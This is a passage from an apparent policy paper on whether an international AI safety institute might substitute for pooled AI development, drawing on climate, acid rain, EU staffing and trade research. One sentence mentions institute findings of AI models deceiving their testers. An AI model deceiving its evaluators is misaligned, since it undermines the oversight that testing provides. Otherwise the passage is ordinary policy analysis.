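The campaign to ratify Kyoto did not weaken after 2005, which suggests that the partnership had not satisfied Australians' demand for action on climate change. The opposition Labor Party promised to ratify the Protocol and won the election of 24 November 2007. Kevin Rudd took office on 3 December, according to RSIS's *The Rise of Rudd and the Fall of Howard* (2007), and his government ratified the Protocol that month, when the partnership was less than two years old.

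Lawrence (2009), in *Australian climate policy and the Asia Pacific partnership on clean development*, attributes Howard's policy largely to the influence of fossil fuel and mining companies and his alliance with the Bush administration, but finds that Rudd's government continued to support the partnership. A government could evidently use the same programme as an alternative to Kyoto or as an addition to it.

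The Australian case is evidence against a strong version of the substitute view, in which any visible cooperation is enough to satisfy the public, but it is weaker evidence against more modest versions. Ratification required fairly little of Australia because its target allowed emissions to rise, and voters had other reasons to remove Howard after eleven years in office. The partnership may also have made his refusal to ratify easier to defend for a year or two, although he had refused three years before it existed. Researchers have since used opinion experiments to test such effects on voters more directly.

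Other members of the partnership moved away from binding targets. At the 2007 UN conference in Bali, Japan called for goals for each industry instead of binding national limits, using arguments much like the partnership's. Japan refused in 2010 to accept a second round of Kyoto targets, and Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw from the Protocol. Both governments had stronger reasons than the partnership for these decisions, so they are weaker evidence of substitution than they appear. Canada had largely abandoned its target by the time it joined the partnership, and Japanese companies had long complained that their American and Chinese competitors faced no limits.

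The partnership had little to displace in the United States, because the Senate would not have ratified Kyoto anyway. Yu concludes that the partnership's founders failed to discredit government action on climate change, and that the partnership did not weaken national policies, despite the risk that it would.

Kyoto was a finished treaty, so Labor could promise Australian voters that it would ratify it on taking office, and they could see whether it did. A politician who thinks a safety institute is not enough has no comparable treaty on joint AI development to promise. An institute might therefore be a more effective excuse than the partnership was, unless supporters of pooling prepare a detailed agreement that governments could sign.

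### Four types of technology agreement

The partnership was one of many technology agreements, some of which achieved much more. *International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change* (de Coninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) sorts these agreements into four types. The last column of the table adds a rough AI equivalent for each.

| Type | Example | What it can achieve | AI equivalent |
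|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge sharing | Asia-Pacific Partnership | Contacts and better-coordinated research at low cost, but little effect on emissions alone | Exchanging test methods and results |
| Joint research, development and demonstration | CERN, ITER | Shared costs and less duplication, with uncertain effects on emissions | A joint safety institute with its own computers, or a joint model |
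| Technology transfer | The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund | Large environmental effects if rich countries pay enough | Giving poorer countries access to models and computing |
| Mandates, standards and incentives | Rules on the design of oil tankers | Direct cuts in pollution within an industry | Binding safety rules for developers |

De Coninck and colleagues find that knowledge-sharing agreements can build trust because officials meet without the pressure of a negotiation. But these agreements can identify what research is needed without bringing in more money to pay for it. An AI institute that began by exchanging findings might likewise identify useful experiments without securing the money to run them.

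Joint research seems to work best on fundamental questions that companies do not yet have a commercial interest in, but even then one member can end it. In July 1980 Japan and West Germany each agreed to pay a quarter of the roughly $1.5 billion cost of an American plant that would turn coal into liquid fuel. The Reagan administration cancelled the project during budget cuts, when oil prices had stabilised and it seemed less urgent. A joint AI project that depended on one government for half its money would run the same risk.

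Technology transfer did more in the ozone case, where it accompanied binding limits and helped more countries accept them. Developing countries had been unwilling to join the Montreal Protocol because of the cost, so in 1990 industrialised countries agreed to a fund that would cover the extra expense of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Donors pledged $2.1 billion to it between 1991 and 2005. But greenhouse gases come from far more sources, so a similar fund for them would have to be many times larger.

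Binding standards can follow a weak agreement, as they did for oil tankers. Before 1978, a treaty required ships to record when they cleaned their tanks or discharged oily water, but left enforcement to the countries where the ships were registered. Most of those countries did not have polluted coasts, and many did little to enforce the treaty. The United States then threatened to close its ports to ships that did not meet its own standards. In 1978 governments agreed on common design rules, which ports could check. American control of access to a large market did more to bring about these rules than the ships' records had.

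De Coninck and colleagues conclude that technology agreements could replace limits on emissions only if they include mandates, standards or large financial incentives. Other technology agreements work better alongside such limits, because research alone postpones most of the effort and misses cheap cuts that are already possible. They assess whether a technology agreement can do the same job as an emissions treaty, not whether a government can avoid a treaty by offering a technology agreement instead.

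### Acid rain and the 1979 Geneva convention

European governments also began with research and weak promises on acid rain, but they later adopted binding limits. In the late 1960s Scandinavian scientists argued that sulphur from other countries' power stations and factories was making their lakes acidic. A joint study of eleven Western countries in the 1970s confirmed that sulphur crossed borders in large amounts. By 1978 Eastern and Western governments had set up a shared monitoring programme called EMEP.

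In November 1979, more than thirty governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. Norway and Sweden had wanted firm limits, but Britain and West Germany resisted them. The Soviet Union wanted a subject on which to continue détente. The treaty committed its members to limit air pollution and reduce it gradually "as far as possible", with no figures or dates. It also incorporated EMEP, a programme for monitoring air pollution across Europe.

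Under EMEP, governments reported their emissions, stations across Europe measured pollution in air and rain, and modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow used weather data to work out where each country's pollution landed. EMEP combined this information into a table of who was polluting whom. If country *i* emits *E*ᵢ tonnes of sulphur and a share *a*ᵢⱼ of it falls on country *j*, then the total falling on *j* from all countries is *D*ⱼ = Σ*a*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢ.

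Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes, of which 40 per cent falls at home, and its neighbour emits 500 tonnes, of which 10 per cent blows across the border. The first country receives 40 + 50 = 90 tonnes. If it alone cuts its emissions by 30 per cent, it still receives 78 tonnes, but if both countries do so, it receives 63. With figures like these, a government could see how much it would gain from a common limit and which neighbours it had to persuade.

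Binding agreements followed quickly. A 1984 protocol secured long-term funding for EMEP, and in 1985 21 countries signed a protocol requiring each to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Countries adopted protocols on nitrogen oxides in 1988 and volatile organic compounds in 1991. A second sulphur protocol in 1994 set a different limit for each country, based partly on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb. Negotiators needed EMEP's data to calculate those limits.

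The members of the first sulphur protocol together cut their emissions by more than half by 1993. Some of that cut was not due to the protocol, since several countries were already moving to cleaner fuels. Monitoring also did not change every government's mind. West Germany went from opposing emission cuts to supporting them in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. Britain stayed out of the 1985 protocol and signed the one in 1994, by which time its power companies were replacing coal with gas for commercial reasons.

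### Why one led to binding limits and the other did not

The most obvious difference is who led each effort. Norway and Sweden, which received other countries' pollution, promoted research because they wanted binding cuts. The United States and Australia promoted the Asia-Pacific Partnership after refusing binding cuts. A safety institute led by governments that hope to build AI together would probably look for ways to prepare for joint development, while one led by a government that already hosts the leading AI companies would have less reason to.

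The partnership's task forces studied whole industries and counted workshops, so their work did not show which governments were falling short. EMEP, by contrast, produced figures for each country, which negotiators could turn directly into limits. An AI institute could similarly track how much computing each member used for large training runs, or how often models developed in one country caused harm in another. Its members might resist because such figures would embarrass some of them and could reveal secrets.

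The wording of the treaties mattered less than one might expect. Unlike the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the Geneva convention had no article on adding protocols, but it gave its members a general duty to reduce pollution and created an executive body that met every year and could set up groups to develop the agreement further. The partnership could have adopted targets, since its committee could amend the charter by consensus, but its leading members did not want any.

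Sulphur was also an easier problem than carbon dioxide. Engineers already knew how to remove it from fuel and smoke, and much of the damage occurred in the region that emitted it. Cutting carbon dioxide meant changing most of the energy system for benefits that would be spread around the world over many decades. Even governments as committed as Norway's and Sweden's might have failed to turn the Asia-Pacific Partnership into a binding treaty.

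For AI, the acid rain case is better evidence that joint research can lead to common limits than that it can lead to pooled development. Each European government cleaned up its own power stations without having to share control of them with its neighbours. An AI institute modelled on EMEP might similarly help its members agree on a maximum size for training runs, while each kept building its own models within that limit.

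## Whether experts sent to international bodies change their loyalties

Neofunctionalists expected political spillover to work partly through officials. They thought people who spent years in a joint body would come to identify with it, take that outlook home, and argue there for more cooperation, which for a safety institute might include pooled AI development. Many of the fusion scientists who worked on INTOR later worked on ITER, but INTOR may not have changed their minds, since people who volunteer for a joint project often already support the idea of working jointly.

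Wolf (1973), in *International Organization and Attitude Change*, compared the functionalist claim with research in social psychology and with surveys of people who had taken part in international organisations. The surveys had conflicting results, according to Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*.

Other researchers studied national politicians, who can vote on foreign policy when they return home. A 1977 issue of the journal International Organization carried two studies of the US Congress. David Karns examined members who had met foreign parliamentarians, and Robert Riggs, in "One small step for functionalism", examined members who had taken part in the work of the UN.

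### How a survey can mislead

Most studies survey an organisation's staff once and compare newcomers with long-serving colleagues. If the veterans are keener on the organisation, they may have been socialised, meaning that they have taken on its norms, or keen people may stay longer.

Suppose 50 enthusiasts and 50 sceptics join an institute in the same year, and nobody ever changes their mind. Each year, 10 per cent of the remaining enthusiasts and 30 per cent of the remaining sceptics leave. After five years, about 30 enthusiasts and 8 sceptics remain, so the enthusiasts' share of the group has risen from half to nearly four-fifths.

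Recruitment can also hide an institute's effect on its staff's loyalties. If the institute hires only enthusiasts, it can't make them much more enthusiastic, so veterans and newcomers will give similar answers however persuasive it is.

Surveying the same people twice solves much of this problem, because researchers can compare each person's answers. Repeat surveys are hard to arrange when staff will only answer anonymously, and something else may have changed everyone's views between surveys. Interviews reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses, but they rely on memory, and few officials will admit to serving their own government if their contract forbids it.

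Even a real change in loyalty may not last. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguishes strategic calculation, role playing and persuasion. An official may support the institute to get promoted, because the job calls for it, or because colleagues were convincing. All three officials might give the same answer in a survey, but only the persuaded one has much reason to give it after leaving the institute.

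### Permanent officials in Brussels

The European Commission ought to be an easy place to find socialisation, because it is powerful, chooses its own staff, and forbids them to take instructions from governments. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) uses 198 responses from surveys of the Commission's most senior permanent officials in 1996 and 2002. In one set of questions, Hooghe asked whether national governments or the EU's own institutions should be central to running Europe, and scored the answers from 1 to 7, with higher scores for favouring the EU's institutions.

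Each extra year of service was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, an official would need 71 years to move up one point. Officials' lives before Brussels mattered much more, and the best predictor was whether they came from a federal country, such as Germany or Belgium, where people are used to dividing power between levels of government.

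By contrast, the scores of the 78 officials who had joined before they turned 30 rose by 0.077 points for each year of service, or about one point in 13 years. Psychologists would expect this, because new experiences make a deeper impression on people who have few earlier ones to compare them with.

Only about a quarter of the officials Hooghe interviewed gave European ideals as a reason for joining, while 39 per cent mentioned their careers. Self-selection therefore seems to explain less of their loyalty than one might expect.

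Hooghe was still comparing different people with different lengths of service. Murdoch and colleagues followed the same people, using surveys of Commission staff from 2008 and 2014. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers looked for pairs of responses that matched exactly on age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry, and found 165. They measured on a five-point scale how far each person thought the Commission, rather than the member states, should lead the EU.

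The Commission had split or merged several departments in 2010 and 2011. Over six years, support for a stronger Commission rose by 0.16 points among staff in departments that kept their structure and fell by 0.16 points among staff in the reorganised ones. The difference is statistically significant, although both changes were small. Women and people who had joined after the age of 30 accounted for most of the difference.

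Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the Commission does socialise its staff and that an unexpected upheaval can reverse the process. Resentment may be a simpler explanation for part of the result, since many staff regarded the splits as hostile and may not have wanted to give more power to the leaders who ordered them. The researchers also acknowledge that unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer the second survey, which would exaggerate the effect.

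### Officials on loan

Seconded national experts, officials whom governments lend to international bodies, have less time than permanent staff to change their loyalties. At the European Commission, their home employer normally keeps paying their salary, and they are supposed to return after a contract of at most four years. In early 2007 the Commission had 1,132 of these experts and 11,263 permanent administrators.

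Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, in *The Compound Machinery of Government*, surveyed 169 current and former experts, most of them Dutch, Swedish or Norwegian, and drew on 50 interviews. The Dutch respondents are the most useful because they include 46 people who were at the Commission at the time and 51 who had left. The table shows how many in each group felt fairly or very strong loyalty to various bodies in their current job.

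| Loyalty to | Dutch experts at the Commission | Dutch experts who had left |
|---|---|---|
| The unit they now worked in | 98% | 90% |
| Their profession | 71% | 81% |
| The Commission as a whole | 70% | 42% |
| The EU as a whole | 63% | 70% |
| The Dutch state administration | 33% | 72% |
| The Dutch government | 13% | 45% |

Experts seconded to the European Commission were loyal to it even though the Netherlands paid them. Those who had left were much more loyal to the Dutch administration. Trondal and colleagues conclude that secondment has little lasting effect on experts' loyalties, apart from a fairly durable attachment to the EU as a whole.

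Even that attachment may not come from secondment. Nobody had surveyed these people before they went to Brussels, and experts often have contacts at the Commission and ask to go there. The groups also contained different people, and chance could easily produce the difference between 63 and 70 per cent in samples this small.

The interviews suggest that experts felt independent while they were away because their home offices rarely contacted them. One Dutch expert's boss visited the department where the expert was working but did not stop by. Some governments were more attentive. Experts from other countries thought that France consulted its people in Brussels directly, and a Swedish government study found that Britain coordinated its experts centrally.

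Later surveys covered more countries. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys surveyed about 400 seconded experts and judged them likely to be fairly independent of their governments. But Murdoch, Trondal and Geys found in *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (2016) that experts were more likely to see themselves as representing their government if their country wanted to keep more powers at national level. If the same is true in AI, officials from the countries that most want to keep control of AI at national level, whom an institute most needs to win over, will also be the most likely to arrive seeing themselves as their government's representatives.

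The type of contract may matter too. *Working for Europe?* (Suvarierol, Busuioc and Groenleer, 2013) used surveys and interviews to compare career arrangements in the Commission and in specialised EU agencies. It argues that officials' contracts shape how they deal with the organisation, and therefore which norms they pick up. In the 2014 survey of Commission staff, however, permanent and temporary employees differed little in their commitment to Europe, so giving everyone at a joint institute a permanent contract would not guarantee more loyal staff.

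### Whether governments change as well

A change in officials' outlook helps pooled development only if it influences their governments' positions. Bearce and Bondanella's *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (2007) did not study officials directly, but examined whether countries that belong to the same organisations develop similar interests.

Researchers in this field cannot observe a government's interests directly, so they often use an "affinity" score based on votes in the UN General Assembly. A common version counts a yes as 1, an abstention as 2 and a no as 3. If *d* is the sum of the differences between two countries' votes in a year, and *D* is the largest sum possible, their affinity is 1 − 2*d*/*D*. Scores range from −1 for countries that always oppose each other to 1 for countries that always vote the same way.

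Suppose two countries agree on seven votes out of ten, differ by one step on two, and oppose each other on one. Then *d* is 4, *D* is 20 and their affinity is 0.6.

Bearce and Bondanella found that joint membership in a larger number of "structured" organisations, roughly those with working bodies and procedures of their own, brought countries' interests closer over time, both worldwide and within regions. Looser organisations had no such effect, and the effect of structured ones weakened as the difference in power between two countries grew.

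Bondanella's dissertation, *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (2009), found that member states' interests converged more in organisations with more internal bodies and a wider range of issues. Her explanation, which she developed in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (Taninchev, 2015), is that these organisations give officials more chances to persuade one another. She also warns that an official can absorb an organisation's norms without changing what their government wants.

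UN votes are an imperfect measure of interests. In the example above, if the resolution that divided the two countries does not come up the next year, their affinity rises from 0.6 to 0.78, although neither country's position has changed. Governments may also change their votes under pressure from a stronger partner.

Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, tried to avoid the second problem by analysing governments' speeches at the UN's annual General Debate. Countries do not coordinate these speeches, and no decision depends on them. The researchers compared countries' speeches before, during and after their entry into the EU. The speeches moved closer to the EU's position once countries were members, and showed no sign of drifting away later. A government that only wanted to gain membership would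 have had its strongest reason to echo the EU's views before it joined, and might have drifted away afterwards.

This is better evidence of socialisation than the votes, but it comes from the organisation where socialisation is most likely. Speaking alike about world affairs is also very different from sharing a strategic technology. France, for example, helped found the European institutions but still has its own nuclear weapons.

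These results favour an AI institute with its own committees and laboratories over a network that meets to exchange findings. They are less encouraging for a group that combines the United States with much weaker partners.

### Staffing an AI safety institute

Founders who want officials to change their outlook face a trade-off. Permanent staff have more time to change, but they stay at the institute, where they have little direct say in national policy. Staff on loan go home, but they may have changed very little by then.

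Postings are normally short. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2026) offers 24 months at first. If Hooghe's figure for young recruits also applied to seconded staff, two years would move them by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and four years by about 0.3. For senior officials the figure would be close to zero. Over twelve years, an institute with 100 posts could send home 600 people on two-year postings or 300 on four-year postings. On Hooghe's figures the total change would be the same, but the shorter postings would spread it over twice as many people. Longer postings would be better if lasting persuasion takes time, and younger staff look like the better choice either way.

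The job an expert takes after a secondment may matter more than the length of the secondment. Someone who returns to a national AI institute can keep working with colleagues from the international body and may advise ministers. This requires the home organisation to take an interest, but many former experts told Trondal and colleagues that theirs had wasted their contacts in Brussels. A government could promise each expert a relevant post before the secondment begins.

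AI specialists can also leave for private companies, which often pay far more than governments. If experts become loyal to their current employer, as the Dutch experts seemed to, an institute researcher who joins a leading AI company will probably come to share its interests, including any opposition to a publicly funded rival. The researcher might still improve the company's safety work, but the government would have lost someone who could argue for pooling within it.

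Security clearance makes socialisation harder. Persuasion depends on people from different countries working closely together, but an institute that handles sensitive models may have to separate staff by nationality. If only American staff could examine an American model's weights, their foreign colleagues would see the results but miss most of the daily work.

Clearance is also a problem for governments, because they vet people for divided loyalties and socialisation tends to create them. One Dutch expert in Brussels recalled that visiting colleagues from home had orders to avoid contact, in case the expert passed on classified information from the Commission. An AI ministry might be just as careful with someone who had spent four years among foreign researchers, and exclude them from the decisions that pooling would involve.

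Experts can be loyal to a joint institute without supporting joint AI development. In the Dutch survey, experts were most loyal to their own unit, and their loyalty to their profession was also high. Researchers who are proud of an independent testing laboratory may not want it to start building the kind of model it tests. Their loyalty would then help keep the institute limited to testing.

An institute could still influence governments without changing anyone's loyalties. The Soviet physicist Velikhov already favoured a joint fusion reactor when he proposed the INTOR workshop, so a survey of its staff might have found no change in his views. The workshop helped him by producing a design that both sides accepted.

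## Whether partial measures weaken support for stronger ones

A safety institute could displace pooled development by satisfying voters, who then stop asking for more. Researchers have tested for this reaction in climate policy by offering a mild measure to some people but not others, then comparing the two groups' support for a stronger one. Because the researchers choose at random who gets the offer, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from a common cause such as general enthusiasm for climate action.

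### A nudge and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six such experiments in 2019. Their strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Their mild one was a "nudge", which steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others. Electricity companies would sign households up for renewable energy but let them opt out.

In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 per cent of them adopted the tax. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent of them adopted the tax.

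The table shows the level of support for the carbon tax in all six experiments. In the first three, the nudge was an extra option. In the last three, people decided on the nudge before they decided on the tax.

| Experiment | People compared | Tax alone or first | Nudge also available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, tax described mildly | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, higher prices stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
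| 2, green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 2, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

On their own, the drops in experiments 1B and 4 could be due to chance, but every climate nudge lowered support for the tax. The retirement nudge in experiment 2 did not, so people don't simply dislike adopting two policies at once. But pairing the retirement nudge with a rise in social security taxes cut support for that rise from 59 to 41 per cent.

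Experiment 3A most closely resembles founding an institute first and proposing pooled development later. Support for the tax fell from a majority to a minority when people decided on the nudge first, but about 86 per cent backed the nudge whether or not they had already decided on the tax. A campaigner who wants both policies should therefore ask for the stronger one first, though governments that can agree only on safety research don't have that option.

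Experiment 3B matters because ministers and officials, not the general public, would negotiate pooled development. Its participants were graduates of a public policy school, and just over half had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the tax fell by about as much as other people's.

The last experiment tested two remedies. Among people who saw the nudge first with no further information, 60 per cent supported the tax. Support was 72 per cent among those who were also told, before deciding on the tax, that the nudge would have little effect because most emissions come from other sources. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support to 73 per cent. Neither remedy made the nudge less popular.

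Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge offered false hope of solving the problem without much cost. In Levy's trade model, by contrast, a partial deal blocks a fuller one because it actually gives the median voter much of what they want. A government can correct false hope by explaining that its institute could not stop the race, and might then lose little support for pooling. That explanation would not sway a voter who already understood the institute's limits and was content with it.

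### Energy savers, landowners and geoengineering

People may also feel that they have done enough themselves. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) surveyed thousands of people in Japan, where the government had urged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Respondents who were first asked to report their own energy saving were less willing to support a carbon tax. The paper attributes this to a sense that there had already been enough progress.

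Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. The effect on support for biodiversity policy was smaller, which again suggests that people mainly discount a stronger measure when it addresses the same problem.

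Other researchers have found little or no harm. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only in some cases where the researchers described a policy as costing individuals rather than industry. Pooled AI development might avoid this effect if voters thought AI companies would bear most of the cost, but avoiding it would be harder if a government raised taxes to buy chips.

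The way a government presents a small step may also matter. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Founders of a safety institute could announce the institute as the first stage of a plan for joint development. But members that hope to avoid a second stage would resist that description.

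Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, raises the same worry on a larger scale. Critics fear that people who hear about a technical fix will lose interest in cutting emissions. In a 2016 study, Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz tested this with more than 650 people in Germany. They told some of them about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then gave everyone a chance to buy carbon offsets. Those who had heard about the spraying bought more, apparently because the idea frightened them.

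Removing carbon dioxide from the air is a less alarming idea, and it had a different effect. In a 2017 study of 984 American adults, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that reading about some removal methods made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn lowered support for cutting emissions. The effect was indirect, and reading about planting forests did not produce it.

An AI safety institute could either weaken or strengthen public support for pooled development. Headlines about a new public laboratory might reassure people, while its reports of models deceiving their testers might alarm them. The institute seems most likely to replace pooled development if its opening gets a lot of attention and its findings get little, which could easily happen if companies insisted on keeping test results confidential.

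These experiments all measure opinions within minutes, before any party or industry has campaigned on the question. Australians had more than two years to consider the Asia-Pacific Partnership, and their campaign to ratify Kyoto did not weaken. A short experiment can't show whether an effect of 10 or 18 percentage points would last that long.

### Regional trade deals and tariffs on outsiders

Trade economists have studied what governments do after a partial agreement. A deal between two countries to cut tariffs on each other's goods is called a "building block" for global free trade if it makes them more willing to cut tariffs on everyone else's, and a "stumbling block" if it makes them less willing. The usual measure is the most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariff, the rate a country charges members of the World Trade Organization that have no special deal with it.

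*Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (Limão, 2006) found that in the Uruguay Round, the global trade negotiations that ended in 1994, the United States cut its most-favored-nation (MFN) tariffs less on products that some country could already export to it on special terms than on products that none could. The comparison allowed for differences between industries and for what other countries offered in the negotiations.

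Karacaovali and Limão (2008), in *The Clash of Liberalizations*, found the same pattern in the European Union, which cut MFN tariffs almost twice as much on goods outside its special deals as on goods inside them. They estimate that the deals kept tariffs on the covered goods, which averaged 4.7 per cent, about 1.4 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been.

Their explanation is that rich countries often give special access in return for cooperation on other matters, such as drugs, migration or labour standards. If the EU cut the tariff for everyone, the favoured countries would lose their advantage and have less reason to cooperate. In 2000 the European Commission used this argument about sugar. It said that cutting the EU's support price by about 25 per cent would cost African, Caribbean and Pacific countries €250 million, and some of those countries sold sugar to the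 EU on special terms. Officials were citing a partial arrangement as a reason to reject a broader reform, as the substitute view predicts. The argument may have been an excuse, since European sugar producers also benefited from the high price.

Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members*, reached the opposite result for ten Latin American countries. They followed tariffs in 100 industries from 1990 to 2001 and estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

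Δ*M* = *a* + *β*Δ*P*

Here Δ*P* is the change in the lowest tariff a country charges any partner on an industry's goods, and Δ*M* is the change in its MFN tariff on the same goods a year later. The term *a* controls for changes common to all of the country's tariffs that year and for the industry's own trend. A positive *β* means that cuts in tariffs on partners are followed by cuts in tariffs on outsiders. If a country charged everyone 15 per cent and then gave one partner free access, Estevadeordal and colleagues predict that it would later cut its tariff on outsiders by more than 3 points, so *β* is a little above 0.2.

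An example shows why. Suppose a machine costs $100 from Japan and $110 from Brazil, and Argentina charges a 15 per cent tariff on both. Argentine buyers choose the Japanese machine for $115, of which the government collects $15. If Argentina then abolishes the tariff on Brazilian goods alone, buyers switch to the Brazilian machine. They save $5, but the government loses $15, so the country is $10 worse off. It can recover the $10 by cutting the tariff on Japanese goods to 8 per cent, so that the Japanese machine sells for $108 and buyers switch back.

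This loss is larger where tariffs are high, as they were in Latin America. American and European tariffs were already low, so a special deal there created less pressure to cut the rest. Latin American governments also mostly exchanged trade concessions for trade concessions and, unlike American and European governments, did not have to protect a reward for cooperation on drugs or migration. Limão studied cuts negotiated in a global round, while Estevadeordal and colleagues studied cuts that governments made on their own. Given these differences, both results can be right.

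Latin American governments were already opening their economies in the 1990s, so *β* might only reflect a common cause. Estevadeordal and colleagues checked this in several ways. They separated free trade areas, whose members set their own tariffs on outsiders, from customs unions, whose members set them together. General support for opening trade should have lowered tariffs in both, but the effect appeared clearly only in free trade areas. They also predicted each country's concessions from those of its partners, and the effect did not weaken.

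Later work has mostly favoured the building-block view. *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs* (Kuenzel and Sharma, 2020) uses worldwide tariff data from 2001 to 2010. It estimates that each percentage point a trade deal takes off a country's tariffs lowers its most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariffs by 0.42 points. The effect comes from countries with deeper deals, which cover more areas of policy. An earlier review, *Regional Trade Agreements* (Freund and Ornelas, 2010), concluded that tariff cuts for outsiders had not stalled, but that nobody had properly tested whether regional deals undermine global negotiations.

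For AI, the most useful lesson may be that the motive behind a partial arrangement matters. Suppose the United States gave an institute's members early access to American models in return for enforcing its export controls on chips. Sharing the technology more widely would then weaken American influence over those members, much as a general tariff cut would have weakened the EU's influence. An institute whose members only exchanged research would not create that problem.

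Karacaovali and Limão also found no stumbling-block effect when a partner joined the EU outright. In their model, the EU can compensate a full member with money if a general tariff cut erodes its advantage. An institute with a common budget might similarly compensate members that would lose from pooling, whereas the scientist in the earlier voting example could not compensate the shopkeeper.

The analogy is still loose. Going from a regional deal to global free trade mainly adds countries, while going from safety research to pooled development requires countries, possibly the same ones, to give up more control. Economists could also compare thousands of tariffs within the same country and year, but researchers will never have that many AI institutes to compare.

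### Organisations that survive without achieving much

A safety institute might also have little effect in either direction because it stops doing anything useful. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, measured how often this happens to international organisations set up to promote free trade among their members. The data cover 1948 to 2013 and include 70 organisations with their own offices and staff.

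Gray first predicted how much the members would trade, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language or border. Subtracting this prediction from their actual trade shows whether they traded more or less than expected. Gray then checked a yearbook of international organisations to see whether each body was still meeting.

| Status | Activity that year | Trade among members | Share |
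|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | At least one meeting | As predicted or higher | about 52% |
| Zombie | Still meeting or listed as active | Below prediction | nearly 38% |
| Dead | Unlisted or inactive | Any level | about 10% |

An organisation can change status, so the shares seem to count each year of its life separately. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, became a zombie in 1994 and was alive again by 2013.

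The measure can overrate an organisation whose members trade heavily for unrelated reasons, and underrate one that does valuable work on something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade after its founding in 1975, then moved into security in 1990 and intervened in Liberia's civil war. Gray notes that it now has what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. This fits poorly with Hoffmann's claim that cooperation stays in low politics, although the members acted because of a nearby war, not because trade had gone well.

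Inactive bodies tended to have less independent staff and to be based in less attractive cities. Gray measured attractiveness by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its own employees for working in a city. For example, two organisations in southern Africa had many of the same members, but one was based in Gaborone, Botswana, which had no hardship pay, and the other in Lusaka, Zambia, where it rose from 10 per cent in 1997 to 20 per cent in 2007. An AI institute could also struggle to attract staff, even in a pleasant city, because of the salaries AI companies offer.

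Estimates of how often organisations close vary. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 of 561 international organisations created since 1815, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. That count covers many more kinds of organisation over a much longer period and does not separate active survivors from inactive ones.

None of these figures shows that an inactive organisation prevents a better one from forming. Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that an organisation that does little can still preserve legal authority, contacts and experience at low cost until governments want them again.

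Gray's example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan. It lost its main purpose as the aid ran out in the 1950s, and its talks on a European free trade area failed. But its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects economic data and reviews members' policies. OECD members still run their own economies. A revived AI institute might likewise take on more research without building anything jointly.

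### Asking the question about AI

No published survey seems to have tested whether hearing about a joint safety institute changes support for pooled AI development. Polls on whether people want more AI regulation cannot show this, because they do not vary what respondents know about the alternatives.

The experiment would be cheap. Researchers could describe pooled development to everyone, after telling a randomly chosen group that their government had joined a safety institute. Another group could be told this and also that the institute can't build models or stop a race. If support for pooling fell among people told only about the institute, but not among those also told its limits, false hope would be the likely cause. If support fell in both groups, people might simply prefer the institute. A fourth group could read some of the institute's more worrying findings, to test whether alarm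 has the same effect as in the German geoengineering study.

The researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 40 per cent, and about 1,560 in each to detect a fall from 50 to 45 per cent. They would also have to contact the same people again some months later, because an effect that fades within a week would give a minister little protection.

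Even a large and lasting effect on voters would not show how governments would act. Few people have firm views on who should own a training cluster, so ministers may decide on pooling with little regard to public opinion. Researchers could put the same choices to officials who work on AI, as Hagmann and his colleagues did with policy graduates, but the officials would still be answering a hypothetical question, with no real budget or rival to consider.

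## Charter clauses that allow or prevent an institute's expansion

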